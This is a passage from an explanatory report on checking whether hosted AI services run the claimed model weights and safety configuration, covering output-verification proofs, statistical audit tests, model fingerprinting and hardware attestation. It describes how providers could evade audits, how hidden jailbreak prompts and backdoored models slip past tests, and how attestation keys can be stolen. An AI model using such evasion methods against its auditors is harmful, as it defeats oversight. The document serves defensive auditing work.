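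*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of this kind for providers that host open models. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer, because rounding affects large values least. It encodes them as a polynomial in 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space the full layer would need for those tokens. The verifier recomputes the layer and compares the values. Each value is a floating-point number, with an exponent that sets its rough size and a mantissa that holds its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the values with matching exponents differ too much on average.

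Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention software produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. Secretly adding a system prompt produced at least 67 mismatches, even when the prompt was a short instruction to praise tacos, and using another model produced at least 125. The method therefore gave no false positives or false negatives in these tests, and creating the proof took the provider only 0.26 milliseconds per token.

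The tested changes were large, though. A provider whose alteration disturbed only 30 exponents would pass if the mantissas also stayed within their limits. Ong and colleagues say that small prompt edits and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect, and that the difference between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic is so small that detecting it requires matching hardware.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with the help of untrusted computers and used TOPLOC to check their work. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The organisers could also check a random sample of the work, paying for valid batches and penalising invalid ones, so cheating on any batch was risky.

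TOPLOC can't show that the large model wrote the text. A provider could have a small, cheap model write the answer, run the finished text through the large model in one fast pass and submit the proof from that pass. All the values in the proof would be correct.

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking the choice of tokens. Their main method, Token-DiFR, requires the provider and the verifier to use the same seed. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, to each token's logit ℓᵢ and taking the largest result:

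zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The verifier computes these values itself and finds the token with the highest value, v. If the provider reported token c, the score is z_v − z_c, which is zero when the two tokens are the same. If the verifier gets 14.20 for "Queens" and 14.19 for "New", and the provider reported "New", the score is 0.01, which is probably due to rounding. A score of 3 would be hard to explain by rounding. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

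In tests on three open models, over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest parties. The method distinguished a 4-bit quantised model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Detecting subtler changes took longer, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the model's stored data on earlier tokens was compressed to 8 bits, because more than 95% of tokens often still matched. The provider does no extra work, and the verifier needs one pass through each answer.

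Detection was worse when the verifier had to accept several honest set-ups. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, pooling runs from two types of GPU made the normal range so wide that the standard score no longer reliably detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a simulated fault that, 1% of the time, picked at random between the two most likely tokens. Detection was restored either by using the same GPU type, layout and software on both sides or by using scores that gave more weight to rare, large differences.

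A third honest set-up, which used different serving software, differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit compression did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main comparison, and they say that users must decide which differences count as noise. That decision determines which kinds of cheating go undetected. They suggest, for simplicity, using 8-bit compression to define the acceptable range, but a provider could then switch to that compression without being detected.

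The need for a shared seed is also a practical obstacle, since providers must let customers set it and disclose how they use it. Requests at temperature zero need no seed, but a dishonest provider could serve the right model only for those requests. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values and needs no seed. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens and sent 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods such as TOPLOC. Like TOPLOC, it can't show which model wrote the text, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both of their methods where the stakes are highest.

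### Faults in the serving system

Rounding usually matters little to anyone who only wants to know how a model behaves. Faults in the serving system can affect behaviour much more. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic attributes the decline to these faults alone and says it did not deliberately reduce quality.

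Anthropic's servers once sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines configured for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. A user who reached the wrong machine once was likely to reach it again.

A second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a question in English might get an answer with a Thai word in it. Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and the third fault came from the TPU compiler. An operation meant to find the most probable tokens quickly sometimes left out the most probable one, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

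The second fault didn't affect customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google, and Anthropic believes the same of the third. An auditor testing through those companies would have missed both. Comparing digests of the weights wouldn't have revealed the faults either, because they were in the software and the routing. Anthropic's own tests didn't catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were too noisy. The company has not said whether refusals changed, so we know only that the faults reduced overall quality.

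Open models have similar problems when several companies host them. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests by Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, in which some hosts matched only 61% to 72% of the reference system's behaviour when the model called tools. Some of these hosts may have quantised the weights, and others may have set up the software badly.

### Recording hardware and software

Hardware can affect security as well as quality. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrated that weight files with matching digests could behave differently on two kinds of hardware, so a safety result from one kind of chip may not apply to another.

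Evaluators should add the hardware and serving software to the manifest, next to the weights and safety configuration. The GPU model, software versions and numerical precision are probably enough to reproduce a refusal rate over thousands of prompts, because small rounding differences tend to average out. Reproducing a single dangerous answer also requires the seed, the layout across GPUs and the batch sizes.

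A laboratory that runs the model itself can collect all of this automatically. On a hosted service, only the provider has this information, and it may use several kinds of chip at once. In that case, the evaluator should ask which hardware and software handled each request, and repeat part of the test on every platform where customers will use the model.

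## What can an outsider establish by querying a model?

An evaluator who can't get hardware and software records from a provider can still send prompts to the service and study the answers. Even a correctly served model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so the evaluator needs statistics to judge whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance.

The usual approach is to test the null hypothesis that the service answers from the reference model under permitted settings. The tester collects answers, measures how far they depart from what the null hypothesis predicts, and rejects the hypothesis if the departure is too large.

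A false alarm occurs when the test flags an honest service, and testers usually set the cut-off so that this happens at most 5% or 1% of the time. The power of a test is its probability of flagging a service that really differs. Power depends on the size of the difference and the number of answers, so the same test can have 99% power against one substitute and 6% against another. We can't interpret a pass without knowing the power, because a test that never flags anything passes every service, honest or not.

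### What the tester can see

A tester is in the strongest position when it has the reference weights, which anyone can get for an open model. The tester can then generate as many reference answers as it likes and calculate the probability of any text the service returns under the reference model.

To test a closed model, an outsider needs a trusted deployment to compare it against. *One Token Is Enough*, a paper from July 2026, describes a customer who buys access through a reseller and takes reference answers from the vendor's own API. It assumes that the customer sees only text and is limited to a few hundred output tokens per audit. The method can catch a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest vendor, because the vendor would be supplying both sets of answers. To check the vendor, an outsider can compare today's answers with answers saved earlier. That may reveal a change, but it can't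 show that the earlier answers came from the model described in the system card.

Some APIs also return probabilities for the most likely next tokens, which are much more informative than text. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" to a question with probability 50% and the service does so with probability 52%. A tester who sees only the answers would need about 4,900 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the API returns the probabilities, the tester could detect it with one request, as long as the gap is larger than the usual rounding differences between machines.

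*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) cites a method by Yang and Wu that compares two models' logits on 300 random queries, but notes that deployed applications rarely expose logits. APIs that return probabilities often give only those of the top five or twenty tokens, and a dishonest provider could falsify them. Most recent methods therefore use only the text a model generates.

### Comparing two sets of answers

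In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare a sample of answers from the service with a sample from the reference model. In their main experiments, they used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, with up to 50 tokens per answer.

For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. They then combine the average counts into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

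MMD = (average match within the reference answers) + (average match within the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two)

If two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, and the service runs the same model, then two service answers should also agree at about 12 positions, as should a service answer and a reference answer. The MMD is then about 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If the service's answers agree with each other at 14 positions on average but with the reference answers at only 10, the MMD is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6.

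Chance alone will make the result differ slightly from zero. To find out by how much, the tester draws both samples from the reference model, computes the MMD, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the service's MMD is larger than 95% of these values, the tester flags the service. A tester who can't generate so many reference answers can instead pool the two real samples and split them at random, though this may reduce the test's power somewhat.

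Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models, comparing each with quantised copies and with a copy whose text carried a hidden statistical watermark. The median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It had more than 50% power against a model fine-tuned for only 42 steps, even when the fine-tuning used code and the test used Wikipedia passages. Fine-tuning on one subject apparently changes a model's answers on others.

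They then audited 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a model) from nine companies that served Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision, and failed it only if it differed from both. Eleven failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together.ai passed every test although it had disclosed that it used quantisation, so either the tested endpoints weren't quantised or the effect was too small to detect. (Liang co-founded Together.ai, as the paper discloses.) Each audit cost less than a dollar.

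### One answer per prompt

A dishonest provider can easily recognise a customer who sends the same prompt ten times, and could answer such customers from the genuine model and everyone else from a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending each prompt only once and taking the prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT.

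The test uses 100 prompts. For each one, the tester gets one answer from the service and generates 100 answers with the reference weights. The tester then scores every answer by ranking each of its tokens by how likely the reference model was to produce it at that point, taking the logarithm of each rank, and averaging the results. An answer scores zero if every token is the reference model's most likely one, and answers with lower-ranked tokens score higher.

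The tester next works out what fraction r of the 100 local answers score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random. If the service runs the reference model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about ten of the 100 fractions should fall in each tenth of the range. To measure the departure from this pattern, the tester sorts the n fractions from smallest to largest and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

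ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

The term (2i − 1)/(2n) is roughly where the i-th fraction would lie if the fractions were evenly spread. A large ω² means the service's answers are too typical, too strange, or too varied for the reference model.

Zhu and colleagues let the share of substituted answers run from none to all and averaged the power over that range. They used three small open models and gave their version of the MMD test the same number of requests:

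| Change to the model | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| 8-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| 8-bit copy of Mistral-7B | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompts (Gemma and Mistral) | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

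Both tests had a false-alarm limit of 5%, so a value of 0.049 is about what we would get by flagging 5% of services at random. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect. That is encouraging for safety testers, although subtler prompt edits would presumably be harder to detect.

In a comparison of detection methods by Cai and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Zhu and colleagues, classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style also failed to detect quantised copies. Asking a model what it is could not distinguish between sizes, versions or quantised copies either. Providers could also escape detection by sending a random subset of requests to the substitute, or by treating benchmark questions differently.

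Random substitution works well against the MMD test because the MMD is the square of the difference in average features between the service and the reference. If a provider sends a fraction q of requests to another model, that difference is q times what it would be under full substitution, so the MMD is q² times as large. Substituting 10% of answers therefore produces only 1% of the MMD that full substitution would.

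### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers serve the same model in different ways. They choose their own default temperatures, limit sampling to the more probable tokens, penalise repetition or add a short system prompt, usually without documenting it. A test that accepts only one exact configuration will raise false alarms about them, but accepting more configurations makes cheating harder to detect, as Karvonen and colleagues found when they pooled two types of GPU.

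In *API-TAIL* (October 2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues try to keep statistical power high while permitting 16 to 19 configurations. They rely on the fact that a change of settings shifts all the answers together, whereas a substitute model that handles every tenth request leaves a few odd answers in an otherwise normal batch.

The tester first runs each returned answer through the reference model and measures how surprising its tokens are. The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the reference model gave it. The tester adds up the surprisals, subtracts the total that the model's own probabilities lead us to expect, and divides by the standard deviation:

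z = (surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If an answer has a total surprisal of 60, and the expected total under the model is 45 with a standard deviation of 4, the answer has a z-score of 3.75.

These scores depend on the temperature, which the provider may have changed, so the tester tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the batch's total score is closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that an honest provider's settings cause.

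Finally, the tester counts the answers whose z is still above 3 and flags the service if the count exceeds a limit. To set the limit, the tester generates honest batches under each permitted configuration, finds the count that 95% of them stay within, and takes the highest of these counts. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, the limit was seven out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they classed as honest based on documentation and a short probe. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They then simulated providers that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model, using 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length. In 13 of the 16, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

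The closest substitute was the hardest to detect. When Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, replaced Qwen3.8-27B, statistical power was 0.33 on short answers and 0.69 on long ones. Power on long answers fell to zero when the substitute ran on the developer's own platform instead of another host, so detection depended on the host as well as the model.

The older rank and MMD tests did worse, with zero power against 10% substitution when calibrated on the same permitted configurations. Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests to their set-up, and developers' comparisons tend to favour their own method. But they also ran the MMD test on Qwen in nearly its original form, with ten answers per prompt, and it still had zero power when a quarter of the answers were substituted. This is consistent with the 77.4% power that Gao and colleagues found, because they altered every answer and permitted only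 one reference configuration.

Whether an endpoint passes can depend on which configurations the test permits. When Mei and colleagues removed the five configurations that penalise repetition, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. Their permitted set also included reduced-precision copies, and endpoints that served 4-bit weights almost always passed the test on short answers. A laboratory that regards a 4-bit copy as a different artefact would have to remove such copies and recalibrate the test. It might then find that the test has little power to detect them, as Zhu and colleagues found with 8-bit copies.

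### Identifying an unknown model

The tests so far check whether a service matches one claimed model. Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap to identify an unknown model behind an application. With eight queries, it identified the correct one of 42 model versions more than 95% of the time.

They selected the eight queries from about 50 candidates, looking for ones that different models answer differently but each model answers consistently under different settings. Some candidates ask the model about itself, such as who created it. The replies are often false (Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4), but a characteristic false reply still helps identify a model. Other candidates make a harmful request, because models refuse in recognisable words, and others mix several languages in one sentence.

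LLMmap uses an existing text-analysis model to convert each query and its reply into a list of numbers. A small neural network then combines the eight lists and picks the most likely version. Pasquini and colleagues trained this network on simulated applications with many temperatures and 60 different system prompts, to teach it to ignore those settings. A second version of LLMmap produces a signature that testers can compare with a database, so they can add new models without retraining.

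This design suits an attacker who wants to know which model to attack, or a customer who suspects that a service runs an entirely different model. It suits a safety auditor less well, because it learns to ignore the system prompt, which is part of the safety configuration. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about fingerprinting in general, which developers design to survive fine-tuning and changes in deployment.

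LLMmap also seems weak at tracing modified models to their originals. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced it for this purpose and found that it ranked the right parent first in only 5 of 22 cases, and among the top three in 11. Its high accuracy on 42 known versions is therefore not a good reason to expect similar results on a fine-tuned model missing from its database.

Testers can combine LLMmap, which gives evidence about which model is answering, with the MMD test, which shows whether its answers differ from the official model's on a particular set of tasks. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied both to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Both methods showed that what one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models.

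### Why a failed match doesn't reveal its cause

A flagged service may be running different weights, but many other things can change its answers. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service every time, while the rank test rarely did. The service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. After they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service 21% of the time.

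A system prompt can have the same effect as a substitute model. One endpoint in the API-TAIL tests openly added its own prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A classifier that blocks some requests would also change the answers, as would a fault like the one in Anthropic's compiler. Perplexity's answers in 2024 were less varied than the reference model's. Although Gao and colleagues had requested a temperature of 1, either a lower temperature or different weights could explain the difference.

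Further tests can narrow the cause. If the gap disappears when the tester sends only harmless prompts, a safety filter is a likely explanation. The tester can also run the reference model with several plausible system prompts and see whether one restores the match. Neither result would be conclusive, because two different changes can have similar effects on a few hundred answers.

Flagging a difference also does not show that it matters. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the MMD and the gap in accuracy (R² = 0.392). A mismatch is therefore good reason to ask the provider for an explanation, but not to accuse it of substitution. Ristea and Mavroudis treat routine maintenance as the usual reason a model changes while its name stays the same, and deliberate concealment as a separate case.

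### What a pass supports

Passing a behavioural test is evidence of equivalence only on the kind of prompts the tester sent, and it can't rule out differences too small for the test to detect. *Real Money, Fake Models* cautions that passing the MMD test doesn't certify faithful serving, since the test compares distributions only on the evaluated samples.

This matters especially for safety claims, because two services could appear identical in a test on ordinary conversations, as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might, and still respond quite differently to dangerous requests. A tester who cares about refusals should include dangerous requests and report those results separately, because combining them with results from harmless prompts will make the difference look smaller.

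The choice of prompts can matter more than the size of the change to a model. *Trust from afar*, a 2026 paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, tested fine-tuned, compressed, adaptive and backdoored variants of GPT-2, a small early language model. One variant passed a test of repeated tokens by switching its behaviour, but a single challenge mixing different kinds of prompt exposed it. A backdoored variant, which behaved differently only when a hidden trigger appeared, passed on every ordinary kind of prompt. One query designed around the trigger exposed it, but a real tester would seldom know what trigger to look for.

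*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an outsider cannot feasibly tell some altered models from the originals by querying them.

A provider that can recognise the auditor can switch models for the audit, without needing cryptography. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test can rule this out on its own, so it also proposes making the provider commit to a model. Natural prompts and requests from ordinary customer accounts make the auditor harder to recognise. But Zhu and colleagues haven't tried their test against a provider that knows exactly how it works, and such a provider might redirect the prompts most likely to expose it.

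### Catching drift and cost-cutting

These limits matter most when a provider is determined to deceive a particular tester. Many of the changes that worry customers and auditors are accidents or attempts to save money, and the people responsible may not try to hide them. A host that misconfigures its software will misconfigure it for the auditor too. A host that replaces a large model with a small one to cut costs must do so for many requests to save much, which makes the substitution easier to detect.

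*One Token Is Enough* argues that a provider that matched the claimed model's answers on arbitrary prompts would in effect be running that model, which would defeat the purpose of cheating. Its prompts are everyday questions that the tester rewords for each audit, so the provider can't prepare for a fixed list.

Query tests also need no permission or help from the provider. Anyone with an account can run one for a few cents or dollars, which makes regular monitoring affordable. A tester that checks an honest service every day at a 5% false-alarm rate will get about 18 false alarms a year. If it repeats each failed test with new prompts and reports only services that fail twice, chance alone should produce about one false report a year. Repeating the test won't help if the tester forgot to allow for a legitimate setting, because the service will fail again for the same reason.

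## How can hardware attest which model and settings were loaded?

Query tests can fail if the provider recognises the auditor. A provider can offer stronger evidence through remote attestation, in which the processor signs a statement about the software it has loaded.

Hardware attestation depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine that the processor isolates from all other software, including the owner's operating system. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so a cloud company can run a customer's program without being able to read or alter it. Recent TEEs can hold a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

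When a customer connects to a model server inside a TEE, attestation works roughly like this:

1. At launch, the processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents. This digest is the launch measurement.
2. The customer sends the server a fresh random value.
3. The server creates a pair of keys for the connection and passes the public key and the random value to the processor.
4. The processor puts both into a report with the launch measurement, and signs the report with a private key that should never leave the chip. The chip's maker has certified the matching public key.
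5. The customer checks the signature, the certificate and the random value, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
6. The customer encrypts its prompts so that only the holder of the connection's private key can read them.

The random value stops the provider from reusing a report it obtained before changing the software. The connection key protects against forwarding the challenge to an honest machine, which can defeat the possession tests described earlier. A dishonest server could still fetch a genuine report from an honest machine, but the customer would encrypt its prompts to that machine's key, so the dishonest server couldn't read them.

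### Weights that arrive after launch

The launch measurement covers only what is in the virtual machine when it starts. A model server starts with an operating system and a serving program, then reads hundreds of gigabytes of weights from disk. Basic attestation therefore leaves out the weights, as noted by Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in TEEs. A server that loaded the original model could produce the same measurement as one that loaded a quantised copy.

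Tinfoil's Modelwrap puts both a digest of the expected weights and the code that checks them into the measured part of the system. Modelwrap downloads a specific commit of a model from Hugging Face, arranges the files in a standard way and packs them into a read-only disk image. It then builds a Merkle tree over the image's 4 KB blocks. Tinfoil places the tree's 32-byte root on the kernel command line, a list of settings that the core of the operating system reads as it starts. The launch measurement covers that line.

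Whenever the serving program reads a block of the weights, a part of Linux called dm-verity checks it against the root and returns an error if it doesn't match. Android phones have used the same method to protect their system files since 2013. If the provider puts a different root on the command line, the launch measurement changes. If it keeps the root and swaps the disk, the model won't load. The measurement therefore determines which weights the machine can load, even though it is taken before any are loaded.

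The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image. Packing a 554 GB copy of Kimi K2, a large open model, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. The checks make reading the weights from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but only when the server starts, and they don't slow answers afterwards.

Anyone can repack a public model with Modelwrap and compare the roots. The root won't match a digest from an ordinary signed manifest, because it covers Modelwrap's disk image, not the separate files. With a private model, customers can see that the root stays the same over time, but they can't tell which model it belongs to unless someone they trust has examined the weights.

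The measured server can also close the gap by hashing the weights itself and adding the digest to its attestation, as Imamura (2026) describes in *Attestable Audit*. The verifier can trust the digest because it has checked the code that computed it. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (September 2026) hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result for every answer. A server that does this should hash the copy in its protected memory. If it hashed the file on disk and then read the file again, the machine's owner could swap the weights between the two reads.

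### Extending the chain to the GPU

dm-verity stops checking the weights once they have left the disk. Most large models run on GPUs, which are separate chips, and data travels to them over a connection that the machine's owner could tap or tamper with. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs can protect models while they run and can attest to their own state. The measured software on the main processor should check the GPU's attestation before sending it any weights. This attestation establishes that the GPU is genuine and has approved firmware (its built-in software), but the evidence about the weights still comes from the main processor.

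*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the summary of a research meeting in May, describes current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models because their weights take up several terabytes. NVIDIA says that its Vera Rubin system extends the protection across a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, which could remove that limit. Outsiders can't easily check such claims. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied the security of NVIDIA's design and list proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles.

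*FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that this kind of attestation depends on particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic uses both for Claude, so it could attest only part of its service this way.

### Including the safety configuration

Attestation can easily cover the fixed parts of the safety configuration too. The provider can put the system prompt, chat template, classifier weights and thresholds on the same read-only disk as the model, or put the digest of a configuration manifest into a field that the processor signs. Imamura describes how "confidential containers" already use the second method. The signed report contains the digest of a policy, and a measured program inside the virtual machine allows only software listed in the policy to start.

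A classifier that the provider updates every day needs a different method, because the launch measurement can't include a file that doesn't exist yet. Some TEEs have a register for this purpose that software can extend but not overwrite. When the server loads a file with digest d, the register's value r changes to

r′ = H(r ‖ d)

The provider keeps a log of all the digests, and the processor signs the current value of the register. A verifier recalculates that value from the log and compares it with the signed one. If the provider has deleted, altered or reordered any entries, the two values won't match.

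Some settings vary with each request, such as a system prompt that includes the date or stricter rules for one account. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the server accounts for these by signing a statement for each answer that covers the model, the inputs, the system prompt and the output. A hardware attestation for every answer would be slow, so the hardware attests once to a signing key, which the server then uses to sign each statement.

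Attestation covers only the software on the attested machines. If a classifier runs on another server, that server needs its own attestation, and the model server must reject any classifier that lacks it. Claude Fable 5, which passes blocked requests to an older model, would need attestation for both models and for the program that chooses between them.

### Comparing an audit with the public service

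Suppose an auditor connects to an attested server in March. The evidence contains three digests: 8f21 for the server software, 4be1 for the weights and 1f6d for the safety configuration. The auditor sends 200 dangerous requests over that connection, and the model refuses 157 of them. The auditor publishes the 78.5% refusal rate with the three digests. In June, a customer's program sends the public service its own random value and gets back a valid report with the same digests.

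If the hardware's protections have held, the customer can conclude that the machine it is connected to loaded the software, weights and configuration that the auditor tested. If the provider had raised a classifier threshold in May, the third digest would differ, and the customer would know that the 78.5% result belonged to another configuration. A security patch to the operating system would change only the first digest. Someone would then have to decide whether the patch affects the result, and a public log of approved measurements can record such decisions.

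A customer who receives a valid attestation can't conclude that everyone else reaches an attested machine. The provider might own ten attested machines and a thousand ordinary ones, and use the ten only for customers whose software requests a report. Attestation protects people only if their own software refuses to send a prompt without it. Users of a chatbot on a website get little protection, since the provider also supplies the code that would check the attestation.

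The measured software may also allow changes after launch that don't alter the three digests. For example, a server might load an adapter sent over the network, or switch off its classifier on a remote command. An auditor has to read the server's code to rule this out. Matching digests also don't guarantee that the customer will get the same answer to the same prompt, because batch sizes and chips can still differ.

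### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working version of this link between an audit and a service. The developer sends encrypted weights to a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes the overall score with a signed statement that ties the score to the digests of the model and the test. This keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the developer, who therefore can't train the model on them.

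A second TEE serves the model to the public. It fetches the signed statement from a public log, loads the developer's model and shuts down if the model's digest doesn't match the expected one. Each answer comes with a statement linking it to the model, the prompt and the audit score.

Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclaves had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a 16-bit copy on an ordinary GPU. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on the GPU. That makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU, though the paper's headline figure is 21.7 times, which matches the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. The researchers expect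 a production version on GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

The enclave had little effect on the scores. On multiple-choice questions, the 4-bit copy scored 51.4% inside it and 52.6% outside, while the 16-bit copy scored 58.9%. The gap between the 4-bit and 16-bit copies matters because the design also lets a developer quantise a model inside a TEE, have the small copy audited and rely on that audit when serving the full model. The signed statement proves that the small copy came from the full model but can't prove that both refuse the same requests, so the audit result should apply only to the copy that the auditor tested.

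Attestation also can't stop a developer from repeating an audit and publishing only the best score. Imamura therefore recommends that anyone relying on an audit specify the required tests and settings rather than accept whatever results the developer presents.

Hardware attestation for AI models has advanced quickly. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (July 2024), Aguirre and Millet presented a prototype that used a server's security chip to tie a fine-tuned model to its training data and code. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (March 2025), Tlaie and Farrell considered trusted execution environments (TEEs) the most promising way to keep a model secret during a remote evaluation, but wrote that nobody knew whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. A few months later, Schnabl and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter model in a TEE.

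Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to specific weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. OpenMined, which develops tools for private data analysis, presented methods at the same workshop for audits in which neither side reveals its secrets. The organisers thought current methods could feasibly prove which version of a model is running, but said many of the approaches discussed were not ready for use at scale.

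### Releasing weights only to approved software

In the examples so far, a customer checks the server before sending a prompt. A developer can use the same evidence to check a server before sending it the key to a model. This helps when, for instance, a bank wants to run a secret model on its own machines and the developer wants to be sure the safeguards stay on.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, published in September 2026, describes a draft standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest identifies the encrypted weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software. It is signed by the model's builder and by a custodian, who runs the service that releases the key for decrypting the weights. When a server requests the key, the custodian's service sends a single-use random value and checks the server's attestation and, if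 the policy requires a GPU, the GPU's attestation. It then encrypts the model key to a connection key included in the attestation, so a middleman who forwards another server's attestation can't decrypt the model key. The server must renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the server must stop serving the model and erase the key.

The published demonstration consisted of two requests. The service released the key to the approved software and refused it to a modified version, whose measurement was not on the list. But the attestations were synthetic, the key was a placeholder, and no TEE or model was involved, so the demonstration tested only the decision rule, not the hardware protection.

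Manifests of this kind could make a safety configuration hard to remove, since a customer who disabled the classifier would change the measurement and lose access to the weights. The manifests don't restrain the developer, who already has an unencrypted copy and can run it with any settings. The approved software also needs careful review, because if it can export the weights, an attested copy can too.

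### Whom the verifier still has to trust

All of this evidence depends on the chip's maker. A maker that certified a false key could produce convincing reports about machines that don't exist. Rival states may not accept that risk with each other's chips. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, Amazon supplied both the security hardware and the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware, so that a verifier can rely on whichever maker it trusts. But every extra machine holds the secret weights and test questions, and a flaw in any machine could leak both.

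Attestation also relies on the chip's firmware. When researchers find a flaw in it, the maker can issue an update and revoke the old version. Imamura points out that audit certificates signed under the old version then fail, so the auditor has to run the test again.

The verifier must also know which software a measurement corresponds to. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, meaning that the same code always compiles to the same bytes, anyone can compute the expected measurement. If the software is secret, the provider has to supply the expected measurement, and the verifier learns only that software matching it is running. A provider could compile its secret code inside a TEE, which would sign a statement linking the source to the compiled program. Imamura proposes running automated security checks on the source in the same way, so that outsiders can see the results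 without seeing the code. The prototype only runs a security scan on a Python script.

Physical access is currently the most serious weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with access to the machine could defeat the latest Intel and AMD protections using equipment costing less than $1,000. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the attacker could extract the keys that sign attestations, which also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation. With such a key, a provider could sign a report listing the audited weights while running a different model.

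Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) by repeating its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat TEEs are supposed to cover.

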